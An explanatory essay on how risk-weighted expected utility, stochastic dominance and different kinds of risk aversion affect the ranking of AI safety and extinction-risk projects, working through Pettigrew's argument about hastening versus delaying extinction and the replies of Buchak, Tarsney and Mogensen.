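# AI safety work that keeps its value whether or not the evaluator is averse to risk

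## What does it mean to judge AI safety work with or without aversion to risk?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work but cannot fund all of it, so someone has to rank the options, such as a team that looks for hidden goals inside an AI model and a programme on how AI systems bargain with one another. Because the results of such projects are uncertain, the standard way to rank them is by expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral evaluator uses expected value alone. A risk-averse evaluator gives the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The two can disagree about a project's sign, meaning whether it is better or worse than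 doing nothing.

### Four futures

A safety project usually shifts probability from some outcomes to others rather than guaranteeing one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) sorts those outcomes into four kinds in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities concern the far future.) In the flourishing future, humanity survives for a billion years with about ten billion people alive at any time, nearly all of them living extraordinarily good lives. The mediocre future covers everything good but not great, including a shorter history with happier people. Extinction means that humanity ends within a century. The long miserable future has the same population and length as the flourishing one, but the vast majority of people live in unremitting pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy.

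Pettigrew also assigns each future a value, measured in years of human life at the highest level of pleasure. The flourishing future is worth 10^19 units, the mediocre one 10^11, extinction 10^4, and the long miserable future −10^19. Extinction and the mediocre future are therefore both very close to zero compared with the other two. Giving the best and worst futures values of equal size assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Pettigrew also assumes that only human pleasure and pain count. Someone with different ethical views would assign different values, perhaps very different ones.

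In this picture, a project changes the probabilities of four futures, and the changes must sum to zero. If a grant lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the combined probability of the other three futures must rise by the same amount, and some of that increase may go to the long, miserable future. Pettigrew argues that this can be enough to lead a risk-averse person to oppose preventing extinction.

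### From expected value to risk-weighted expected utility

Philosophers use "utility" for a number that measures how good an outcome is. Suppose a trip to the beach has utility 2 if the day is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The trip's expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

The risk-averse rule builds on a second way to calculate that 4. In the worst case, the trip yields 2. With probability 0.8 it yields at least 1 more, and with probability 0.4 a further 3. The trip is therefore worth 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

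Lara Buchak, the philosopher whose example this is, proposed changing one thing. Before multiplying each gain by the probability of getting at least that much, pass the probability through a risk function r, which never decreases as the probability rises and leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. With outcomes ordered from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

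The usual example of a risk function is r(p) = p^k. If k = 1, REU equals expected value. If k = 2, the 0.8 shrinks to 0.64 and the 0.4 to 0.16, so the beach is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. A weighted average gives the same answer if the cold day's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.36, the warm day's rises from 0.4 to 0.48, and the hot day's falls from 0.4 to 0.16. The warm day gains weight even though it isn't the worst case, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the outcomes as well as on its probability.

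*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses three bets to show that options with the same expected utility can differ greatly in risk. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. All three have an expected utility of 4.5. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p², the small coin flip is worth 1.75, the lottery almost exactly −1, and the large coin flip about −500,000.

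The rule also values improvements differently depending on whether they raise the good or the bad outcome. In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed considers a bet on a fair coin that wins or loses one dollar. With r(p) = p², the bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2, or minus 50 cents. Adding 67 cents to the losing side would make it acceptable, as would adding 2 dollars to the winning side, so a dollar added to the losing side raises the bet's value three times as much.

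Comparing a gamble with a sure thing is the easiest way to see how much risk aversion a given k represents. Pettigrew's birdwatcher can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If her k is above about 1.03, she chooses the safe reserve. At k = 1.5, which Pettigrew counts as moderate, she would accept a guaranteed 35 or so instead of the gamble, and at k = 2 she would accept any guaranteed number over 25.

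Economists usually mean something else by risk aversion. They say a person turns down a fair bet on money because each extra dollar adds less to her life than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates the two ideas with an example of two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to give up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, but only the second is averse to risk as such. A person can have both reasons for caution. The distinction matters for the four futures because the numbers there already measure goodness. If each further happy life counts as much as the one before, as Pettigrew assumes, the economists' explanation doesn't apply, and any remaining caution must come from the risk function.

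### Is it rational to weight the worst more heavily?

In expected utility theory, a choice depends on how much a person values each possible outcome and how likely they think it is. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds a third factor, which is how much weight worse outcomes should get relative to better ones. In her view, rationality does not determine this weight, just as it does not determine a person's tastes.

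Her best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Under expected utility theory, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires that 0.11 times the utility of a million exceed 0.10 times the utility of five million, and the second requires the reverse. REU allows both preferences. For example, suppose five million has twice the utility of one million, and r(p) = p². The first lottery is then worth about 0.99, less than the sure million's 1. In the second pair, the chance of five million is worth 0.02, more than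 the 0.012 for the chance of one million.

Defenders of expected utility reply that the common pattern of choices is a mistake, and that any theory permitting it is mistaken too. Ahmed argues for this by adding a dollar to what the first lottery pays in the 89 percent event, so that it pays slightly more than a million. The chooser still takes the sure million. Now suppose she can find out, before choosing, whether the 89 percent event has happened. If it has, the lottery is a dollar better. If it hasn't, the lottery gives her ten chances in eleven of five million, worth 1.65 on the same figures, and she prefers it. She would take the lottery whatever she learned, yet she refuses it without the information and would rather not have the information. Ahmed finds this shift irrational. Buchak accepts it, because information can rationally lead a person to an act that is in fact worse for her,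 and beforehand the risk of that may not be worth running.

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, looks at choices made in sequence and argues that people whose preferences violate the principle (roughly, that outcomes two options share should not affect the choice between them) can settle on a plan when another available plan would do better in every possible state of the world. Briggs also points to a practical problem: under REU the parts of a larger gamble have no stable value of their own, so the worth of a grant depends on everything else that might happen. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that once outcomes include everything a person cares about, Buchak's model can come out risk-seeking on one natural way of stating Allais's gambles. Whole futures of humanity are about as inclusive as outcomes get, so REU can still be applied to them,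 but the objection weakens the support that REU draws from small bets about money.

Buchak grants that risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory has drawbacks but denies that they make it irrational. Pettigrew, who later applied REU to extinction, was then among the critics who held that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Because this dispute is unsettled, a funder has a reason to look for projects that do well under both theories.

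### Three attitudes under one name

REU, applied to how the world turns out, captures an aversion to the worst outcomes. People who call themselves cautious often mean difference-making risk aversion instead, a dislike of one's own action doing nothing or doing harm. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, begins with a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but many people are reluctant to take it because they would almost certainly save nobody. Someone averse to the worst outcomes may take that gamble even if it could save only 900 people, because they most want to prevent an outcome in which 900 people die.

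In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of risk aversion in the case of extinction. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid working on extinction risk, because the chance that her contribution decides the outcome is tiny. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who is risk averse about how the world goes.

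Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) go further in *On the desire to make a difference*, arguing that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. In their example, a coin decides whether the world is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) if the agent does nothing. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. B is plainly better for the world, because each option gives an even chance of 10, and the other half of the time A leaves the world at 20 and B leaves it slightly above 20. Yet A is certain to make a difference and B might make none, so a person averse to making no difference picks A. If r(p) = p² is applied to the difference made, she switches to B only when its payoff on tails exceeds 40. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who cares only about outcomes. Still, this kind of risk aversion is common, and a funder usually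 knows much more about what a grant changes than about how good the world is overall.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person may accept a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls but decline the same bet on an urn whose mix she doesn't know. One way to model this is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, calculate each option's expected value under each probability, and rank the options by their lowest expected value. Milder versions average the lowest and highest values. A person can have any combination of attitudes to risk and ambiguity. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) gives axioms for a model that accommodates both.

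A hypothetical safety measure shows how much risk-averse and risk-neutral evaluations can differ. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI development goes badly and leaves the world worth 0, and a 90 percent chance that it goes well and leaves it worth 100. The measure would raise the value of the bad outcome to 20, but it would also slow useful systems a little, lowering the value of the good outcome to 99.

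| Way of judging the project | Calculation | Value compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 | +1.1 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes, r(p) = p² | (20 + 0.81 × 79) − (0 + 0.81 × 100) | +2.99 |
| Difference-making risk aversion, r(p) = p² | −1 + 0.01 × 21 | −0.79 |
| Ambiguity aversion, chance of the bad case between 2 and 18 percent | 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 20 | −0.58 |

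An evaluator averse to the worst outcomes values the project nearly three times as highly as a risk-neutral one, because the benefit comes when the world is at its worst. An evaluator with difference-making aversion gives it a negative value, because the measure does slight harm nine times in ten. The ambiguity-averse evaluator objects only because the 10 percent probability is a guess, and she would agree with the risk-neutral evaluator if the figure were firm. Even with a range of 2 to 18 percent, she would judge the project's value negative only if she put more than about 83 percent of her weight on the least favourable probability.

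Her objection also depends on judging the project by its own effect. Greaves and colleagues distinguish ambiguity about the difference one makes from ambiguity about the value of the world. If she judges the value of the world as a whole, the least favourable probability is 18 percent instead of 2 percent. At 18 percent, the project raises expected value from 82 to 84.78, so she approves it.

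## When is a project good at every level of risk aversion?

Funders rarely know how risk-averse they should be, and members of the same grant committee may disagree about it. They don't have to settle the question if they find projects that are better than doing nothing at every level of risk aversion. Economists test for this using stochastic dominance, which compares the whole range of possible results from two options without assuming a particular attitude to risk.

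### Two kinds of dominance

One option first-order dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin. The first pays $1 on heads and the second pays $2 on tails. The second ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but both offer the same chance of at least $1 and only the second offers any chance of $2, so there seems to be no reason to prefer the first. No evaluator who uses REU would prefer it, even one who likes risk, because the risk function never decreases, so a better chance of reaching some level of value cannot count for less.

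Few projects meet this standard, because a safety measure that makes the best outcome even slightly worse fails it, however much it helps elsewhere. Second-order dominance is less strict, because it lets a gain among the worse outcomes make up for a loss among the better ones, but not the reverse. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024), which cites founding papers from 1969 and 1970, defines one option as dominating another if it is at least as good for everyone whose utility function is increasing and concave. With a concave function, each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before.

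That definition describes the economists' kind of caution, but it also fits people whose caution lies in how they weigh probabilities. The connection comes from work on rank-dependent utility, the family of theories that includes REU. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) changed one axiom of expected utility theory and obtained a rule that transforms probabilities instead of payments. REU takes the same form when the numbers assigned to outcomes already measure goodness. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (2019) shows that, for rules of this form, one option second-order dominates another if and only if it is at least as good under every convex transformation of the probabilities. A convex function is one whose slope never falls, and p^k is convex whenever k is 1 or more.

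People can have both kinds of caution at once. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (Wang and Wu, 2024) reports the general result, which goes back to Chew, Karni and Safra (1987). A rank-dependent evaluator who doesn't look only at the worst case respects second-order dominance exactly when her utility function is concave and her risk function is convex. The test therefore covers both coffee drinkers described earlier.

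### The running total

A reader can check for second-order dominance by hand, starting with a list of the outcomes from worst to best. For each step up the list, the reader multiplies the project's change to the probability of reaching at least the higher outcome by the difference in value between the two outcomes. If the running total of these products, added from the bottom of the list up, never falls below zero, the project second-order dominates doing nothing. The final total is the change in expected value.

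The earlier hypothetical safety measure raised the value of a bad outcome, which had a 10 percent chance, from 0 to 20 and lowered the value of the good outcome from 100 to 99. The probability of at least 20 rises from 0.9 to 1, which adds 0.1 × 20 = 2. The probability of at least 99 stays the same. The probability of 100 falls from 0.9 to zero, which subtracts 0.9. The running total is 2, 2, then 1.1, and it never turns negative, so the measure passes. The measure does not first-order dominate doing nothing, because it removes any chance of reaching 100, and someone who likes risk enough (k below about 0.46) would reject it.

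Suppose two projects shift probability among the four futures. Project A raises the odds of survival but makes a long miserable future slightly more likely. Project B is a safeguard that slightly reduces the chances of extinction and of misery. The figures are illustrative.

| Future | Value | Doing nothing | Project A (survival) | Project B (safeguard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long miserable future | −100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.045 |
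| Extinction | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Mediocre | 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Flourishing | 100 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The probability of an outcome at least as good as extinction is 0.95 if the funder does nothing, 0.94 under A and 0.955 under B. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| At least this good | Step in value | Change in probability, A | Running total, A | Change in probability, B | Running total, B |
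|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 | −0.01 | −1.0 | +0.005 | +0.5 |
| Mediocre | 10 | +0.04 | −0.6 | +0.01 | +0.6 |
| Flourishing | 90 | +0.02 | +1.2 | 0 | +0.6 |

Project A adds twice as much expected value as B, but it fails the test at the first step. Project B passes and even first-order dominates doing nothing, because none of its changes in probability is negative. The REU figures show what this means for evaluators with different values of k.

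| Change in REU | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +1.20 | −0.20 | −1.54 |
| Project B | +0.60 | +1.09 | +1.51 |

The test works because a convex risk function is steepest at high probabilities, and the chance of getting a given outcome or better is highest at the bottom of the list. With r(p) = p², the slope at p is 2p. A small change in the chance of extinction or better, which starts at 0.95, therefore has a weight of 1.9. A change in the chance of at least a mediocre future has a weight of 1.4, and a change in the chance of flourishing has a weight of 0.6. Multiplying Project A's three contributions of −1, +0.4 and +1.8 by these weights and adding the results gives −0.26, close to the exact figure of −0.20. Other convex functions give other weights, but the weights never increase on the way up the list. If the running total stays at or above zero, every loss is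 offset by gains lower on the list that carry at least as much weight.

A project that passes the test may not be the best choice. If the same calculation compares B with A instead of with doing nothing, the running total is +1.5, then +1.2, then −0.6, so neither project dominates the other. A is better than B for anyone with a k below about 1.34.

### Any rise in the worst outcome fails

If a project makes the worst outcome more likely, its first entry is negative, and no entry further up the list can offset that. This is true even if the increase is only one in a billion, and whatever value is assigned to the worst outcome.

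The power functions p^k show why the strict test must be so severe. As k grows, all the terms in REU shrink, but those with the highest probabilities shrink most slowly. The chance of avoiding the worst outcome is the highest probability on the list, so a reduction in it eventually outweighs every gain elsewhere. Any project that makes the worst outcome more likely therefore has a limit, a value of k above which REU ranks it below doing nothing. Project A's limit is about 1.87. At that value of k, Pettigrew's birdwatcher would accept a guaranteed 27 or so species in place of an even chance of 100.

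If Project A instead raised the chance of misery by only a tenth as much, from 5 to 5.1 percent, and the difference were added back to the chance of extinction, it would still fail the strict test, but its risk-aversion limit would rise to about 6.2. A birdwatcher that cautious would rather see two species for certain than have an even chance of seeing 100. Few funders are that cautious, so the revised project would be good for nearly all of them.

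It is hard to be sure that any real grant won't make the worst outcome slightly more likely, so a strict claim of robustness is very hard to support. It is more useful to claim robustness over a range, such as "better than doing nothing for every k up to 3", and to give the probabilities and values behind the claim. A funder can then argue about whether 3 is cautious enough.

Economists also define weaker forms of dominance, third-order and higher, which rank more pairs of options because fewer people have to agree. Wang and Wu show that these hardly help with REU, because the only rank-dependent evaluators who respect them are those who mix expected utility with the value of the worst possible outcome, in fixed proportions. Nobody with the risk function p^k and k above 1 does this. Among the evaluators who remain, those whose utility is just the value in the table approve of Project A whenever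 they give expected value any weight at all. A long miserable future is possible with or without the project, so the worst case stays at −100 and only the expected value improves.

Whether Project A passes also depends on which future someone ranks worst. A person who thinks any human future is better than none would rank extinction below misery. On that ranking, Project A raises the chance of getting each future above extinction or a better one, so it first-order dominates doing nothing, whatever numbers she assigns to the four futures. Project B passes on either ranking.

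All of this applies to people who care how the world turns out, but not to those with difference-making risk aversion, which Greaves and colleagues show can violate even first-order dominance. Suppose Project B works only by turning some would-be cases of extinction and misery into mediocre futures. It then has a 0.5% chance of adding 10 and a 0.5% chance of adding 110, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected contribution is 0.6. Applying r(p) = p² to the difference made reduces that to 0.0035, so a funder with this attitude would prefer a guaranteed benefit of 0.01.

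### Can uncertainty about everything else settle the matter?

Tarsney argues that expected value may be a better guide than these examples suggest, even for very cautious people. He considers an action with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, the action doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing causes no deaths. But someone who cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about everything her choice doesn't affect, from the welfare of past animals to life in distant galaxies.

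For any total value x, the action raises the world's total to x or above if it succeeds and the rest of the world would have fallen short of x by no more than two lives. It lowers the total below x if it fails and the rest of the world would have reached x with less than one life to spare. If the uncertainty about the rest of the world is so wide that neighbouring totals are almost equally likely, the first case is nearly twice as probable as the second. When the first case is more probable at every x, the action first-order dominates doing nothing, and an REU evaluator must accept it however large her k.

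The uncertainty does not have to be enormous when the stakes are small. Tarsney imagines someone who is 95 percent sure that the value of everything else lies within 500 lives of her best guess. She can take an action that has a one-half chance of causing a death and some chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the action once the chance of success exceeds 0.25, and dominance requires it at about 0.2523. The gap is much wider for long shots. If success would save 2,000 lives, expected value favours acting above a probability of 0.00025, but dominance does not require it until about 0.0030, which is twelve times as high.

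Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved a general version in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. Whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, there is an independent risk that, when added to both, makes the first gamble first-order dominate the second. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough to make accepting the gamble dominate declining it, and they note that the risk of losing a job can be that large. The background risk needs thicker tails than a normal distribution, so that extreme values don't become rare too quickly. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) adds that every sufficiently large heavy-tailed risk has this effect, so a person who turns down small favourable gambles while facing such risks either violates dominance or is considering each gamble in isolation.

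Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah to show how distant galaxies can bear on a grant. Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a one in ten chance of 1,500. Either choice looks reasonable. But suppose a box will afterwards give him a random number of further years, possibly thousands, which may be happy or unhappy. The safe option then no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other, so he no longer has a reason to play safe.

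If background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, the shape Tarsney uses in his examples, Project A dominates doing nothing only when the middle half of the distribution spans more than about 168 points. For comparison, the miserable future and the flourishing one are 200 points apart. With a narrower spread, A fails even second-order dominance, so someone sufficiently risk-averse can still reject it. Shrinking the grant doesn't lower the 168-point threshold, because a project a thousand times smaller changes every probability a thousand times less but leaves the futures just as far apart.

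On Pettigrew's figures, the required spread is on the order of 10^19 years of excellent life. Tarsney puts the spread of our uncertainty about the universe at no less than a billion lives, which is smaller by a factor of at least a hundred million. He adds that the true spread may be far larger, because there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe and we know almost nothing about whether average welfare elsewhere is good or bad. His extinction example is also an easier case than Project A. It compares saving 100 lives for certain with reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion, so choosing to reduce the risk can lose at most 100 lives, whereas Project A can lose as much as it can gain.

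The argument also requires the background to be independent of both the choice and its results, and much of our uncertainty about the value of the world isn't. For example, Tarsney notes that more than 10^21 vertebrates have probably lived on Earth. How much they add to the background depends on how much a fish's life counts, which may also affect the value of any future that contains animals or other nonhuman minds. Suppose we are uncertain only about how much minds matter, so that one unknown positive number multiplies the value of all four futures. Whatever that number is, the chance that the world ends up worse than extinction is 5 percent without Project A and 6 percent with it, so no amount of this kind of uncertainty could make A dominant.

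Humanity's future and the rest of the universe are also likely to share the uncertainty about whether lives are good or bad. Someone who suspects that most lives in the universe contain more suffering than happiness has a reason to expect the same of humanity's future, and evidence that technological civilisations tend to end in misery would be a reason to expect less of both. Project A would then do most of its good if the universe is already going well and most of its harm if it is going badly, which a risk-averse person wants to avoid.

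A defender of the argument could take each moral view separately, treat only the remaining uncertainty as background, and check for dominance again. If A dominated on every view, that would strongly support the argument. But A may have a negative expected value on a view that most lives are bad, and independent background uncertainty cannot make an option dominate one with a higher expected value.

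## Can preventing extinction be a bad bet for a risk-averse person?

Project A, the survival project in the worked example, failed the running-total test on invented figures. Pettigrew goes further, using figures that grant longtermists one of their main assumptions to argue that a moderately risk-averse donor should prefer a charity that hastens human extinction over one that prevents it. He offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. In the version published in *The Monist* in 2024, he adds that the conclusion seems wrong to him, although he can't find the step that fails. One of his targets is Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which argues that the case for putting the far future first still holds under risk aversion.

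### Two imaginary charities

The donor can keep the money or give it to either the Happy Future Fund or the Quiet End Foundation. The Fund lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000, while the Foundation raises it by the same amount through peaceful and painless means. The probability the Fund takes away from extinction goes to the other three futures in proportion to how likely they already were.

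| Future | Value (years of excellent life) | Chance if the donor does nothing | Change from the Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | +1.01 × 10^−10 |
| Mediocre | 10^11 | about 98.999% | just under +10^−5 |
| Extinction | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | −10^−5 |
| Long miserable future | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | +1.01 × 10^−12 |

The signs in the last column are reversed for the Quiet End Foundation. The flourishing future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one because Pettigrew grants the longtermists' view that human well-being will probably continue its long rise. Both the 2022 draft and the published paper give the change in extinction risk as one in ten thousand in words, but as one in a hundred thousand in the fraction printed beside them. The fraction must be right, since only it gives the gain in expected value that Pettigrew reports for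 the Fund, about a billion years of excellent life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about seven thousand years, so a risk-neutral donor would clearly prefer the Fund.

The next table splits the Fund's effect on REU into the steps of the running total, in millions of years, with r(p) = p^k.

| Step | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From misery up to extinction | −10.1 | −15.2 | −20.2 |
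| From extinction up to mediocre | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| From mediocre up to flourishing | +1,010 | +4.8 | +0.02 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 | −18.2 |

The Foundation's totals are the Fund's with the signs reversed, so at k = 1.5 the Foundation comes first, doing nothing second and the Fund last. Pettigrew states this result for k of 1.5 and above, but on his figures the order reverses at about 1.41. At that level of caution, which is not extreme, his birdwatcher would take 38 species for certain over an even chance of 100.

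The result comes mostly from giving less weight to flourishing, rather than more weight to misery. Between k = 1 and k = 1.5, the loss from the added chance of misery grows by half, while the gain from the added chance of flourishing shrinks by a factor of about 200. The risk function treats a chance of 1 in 100,000 as if it were about 1 in 32 million, so a donor who reasons this way gives the flourishing future almost no weight because it is so unlikely. If flourishing instead had a 30 percent chance and misery 0.3 percent, which keeps the odds at a hundred to one, the Fund would beat doing nothing up to a k of about 4.8, a level of risk aversion at which the birdwatcher would settle for four species. Someone who thinks a very good future is fairly likely therefore has much less reason to worry about the argument than someone who thinks it is very unlikely.

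### Which assumptions matter

Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions and finds that, at k = 1.5 or above, neither the prior chance of extinction nor the size of the donation's effect changes the ranking. The ranking is the same whether the prior is his 1 percent, the 1 in 50 that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave in August 2022, or the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6. Both results make sense given how the model distributes probability, since a larger effect increases the gain at the top and the loss at the bottom by the same factor.

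Counting more kinds of beings doesn't help much either. If animals and digital minds multiply the value of every future equally, the ranking doesn't change. If they would exist in large numbers only in the long futures, both the possible gains and the possible losses grow, and the risk-averse donor has more reason to avoid the Fund. Pettigrew adds that the welfare of livestock has fallen while that of humans has risen, so human history may be the wrong basis for predicting future welfare.

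Values with no bad counterpart do make a difference. A flourishing future might contain art and science that are good in themselves, beyond the pleasure they give, while their absence from the miserable future would be neutral. On Pettigrew's plots, this puts the Fund back ahead at k = 1.5 if it multiplies the value of the flourishing future by more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 if it multiplies it by more than about 8.5. (Working from his table gives slightly higher thresholds, 2.9 and 9.) Someone could also hold that the existence of intelligent beings is good however they live, which would raise the value of the miserable future too. Pettigrew rejects this because he thinks we value human existence for what people can do with it, and people in the miserable future never get to do those things.

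He also considers the case where both charities improve the future as well as changing the odds of having one, since even a foundation working for extinction could spend some of its money on improving the future in case there is one. In effect, the flourishing future becomes twice as likely and the miserable one n times less likely. At k = 1.5, the Fund quickly regains its lead as n rises. At k = 1.7, n must be nearly 5, and at k = 2 even n = 9 isn't enough.

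The 1 in 10 million chance of misery is the most doubtful figure, because nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten, or probably even a factor of a thousand. At k = 2, the Fund is better than doing nothing once that chance falls below about 1 in 100 million. At 1 in a billion, it remains better until k passes 200. This is because nearly all the probability taken from extinction goes to the mediocre future (the middle row of the table), which is worth a million years to the donor in expectation, and this gain doesn't depend on an unlikely outcome. The gain is much smaller than the loss from misery only because Pettigrew assumes such a high chance of misery.

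Pettigrew argues that appealing to vague probabilities doesn't help the longtermist, because the Foundation is the better choice under every probability function in a wide range, and any sensible rule for vague beliefs favors an option that is better under all of them. His range covers different chances of extinction. If it also included lower chances of misery, the Foundation would no longer be better under every function for a moderately risk-averse donor.

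### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak, whose rule Pettigrew uses, reaches a conclusion about existential risk that sounds opposite to his. She distinguishes two kinds of long-shot giving. Existential insurance, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons or a programme to prepare for pandemics, lowers the chance of something far worse than the status quo. An existential lottery ticket raises the chance of something far better, such as the settlement of Mars. She compares both with a programme that is almost certain to do a little good, such as handing out bed nets against malaria.

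In her example, a bad event is worth −100, the ordinary case 0 and a triumph 100. Insurance moves one percentage point of probability from the bad event to the ordinary case, the ticket moves one point from the ordinary case to the triumph, and the steady programme makes the ordinary case slightly better. Each adds 1 to expected value, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent. Suppose r(p) = p² and the bad event and the triumph each start with a 5 percent chance. Insurance then adds 1.91 to REU, the steady programme 1.00 and the ticket 0.11.

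When the expected values are equal, risk-averse donors always rank the three in that order, and donors who like risk rank them in reverse. So risk aversion alone never makes the nearly certain good the best of the three. A donor who puts bed nets first out of caution must be averse to something else, such as poorly known probabilities or making no difference.

Buchak and Pettigrew differ over which outcome is worst. In Buchak's examples, it is a nuclear war or a pandemic, so preventing one is insurance, and a risk-averse donor should want more of it. In Pettigrew's model, the worst outcome is a long, miserable future. Preventing extinction is then mostly a gamble, because nearly all the expected gain comes from a slightly higher chance of a flourishing future, and the chance of a miserable one also rises slightly. To know whether a safety grant is insurance, a funder therefore has to judge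 what would happen after the grant prevented a disaster. A grant that prevents a war after which people would have lived on in misery is insurance on both views.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The argument so far applies only to donors who are themselves risk-averse, but Pettigrew has a second version that is meant to apply to everyone. It starts from Buchak's Risk Principle, which says that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if she knows it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is near the limit of the reasonable. For a power function, that means a k of about 2.6, well above the value at which Pettigrew's ranking reverses.

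Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes the case Buchak uses to support the principle. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if the muscle is pulled. Buchak thinks that if you don't know how he feels about risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Since nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, she concludes that decisions affecting mainly them, such as climate policy, should be very risk-averse.

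Pettigrew finds the principle too strict. He thinks a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance is extremely cautious shouldn't determine your choice, and that a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens would refuse the risk. He accepts a weaker asymmetry in favour of caution that applies only when someone could be harmed. In his example, the leader of eight climbers roped together must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on up a dangerous section. All eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that the more cautious people in a group should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them. Because most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he suggests that even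 a risk-neutral donor may have to choose as a risk-averse one would.

How much this shows depends on how the donor combines people's attitudes to risk, and the method Pettigrew sketches works against his conclusion. He suggests, only as an illustration, a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, with larger weights for the cautious. REU under an averaged function is the average of the separate REUs. On his figures, a risk-neutral person counts the Happy Future Fund as a gain of 1,001 million years, and a person with k = 2 counts it as a loss of 18 million. If risk-neutral people receive as little as 2 percent of the weight and people with k = 2 receive the rest, the average favours the Fund. Averaging the values of k instead would restore his conclusion, so his second argument needs a reason to prefer that method or a similar one.

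Mogensen (2024), in the published version of the same paper, challenges the idea's basic premise. An example from the 2022 draft illustrates the main point. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and a gamble on a fair coin would give one of them 11 and the other 0. If both have the risk function p², each values the gamble at 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Yet the gamble is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so a donor who applies REU to the total, as Pettigrew does, would take it against both people's wishes.

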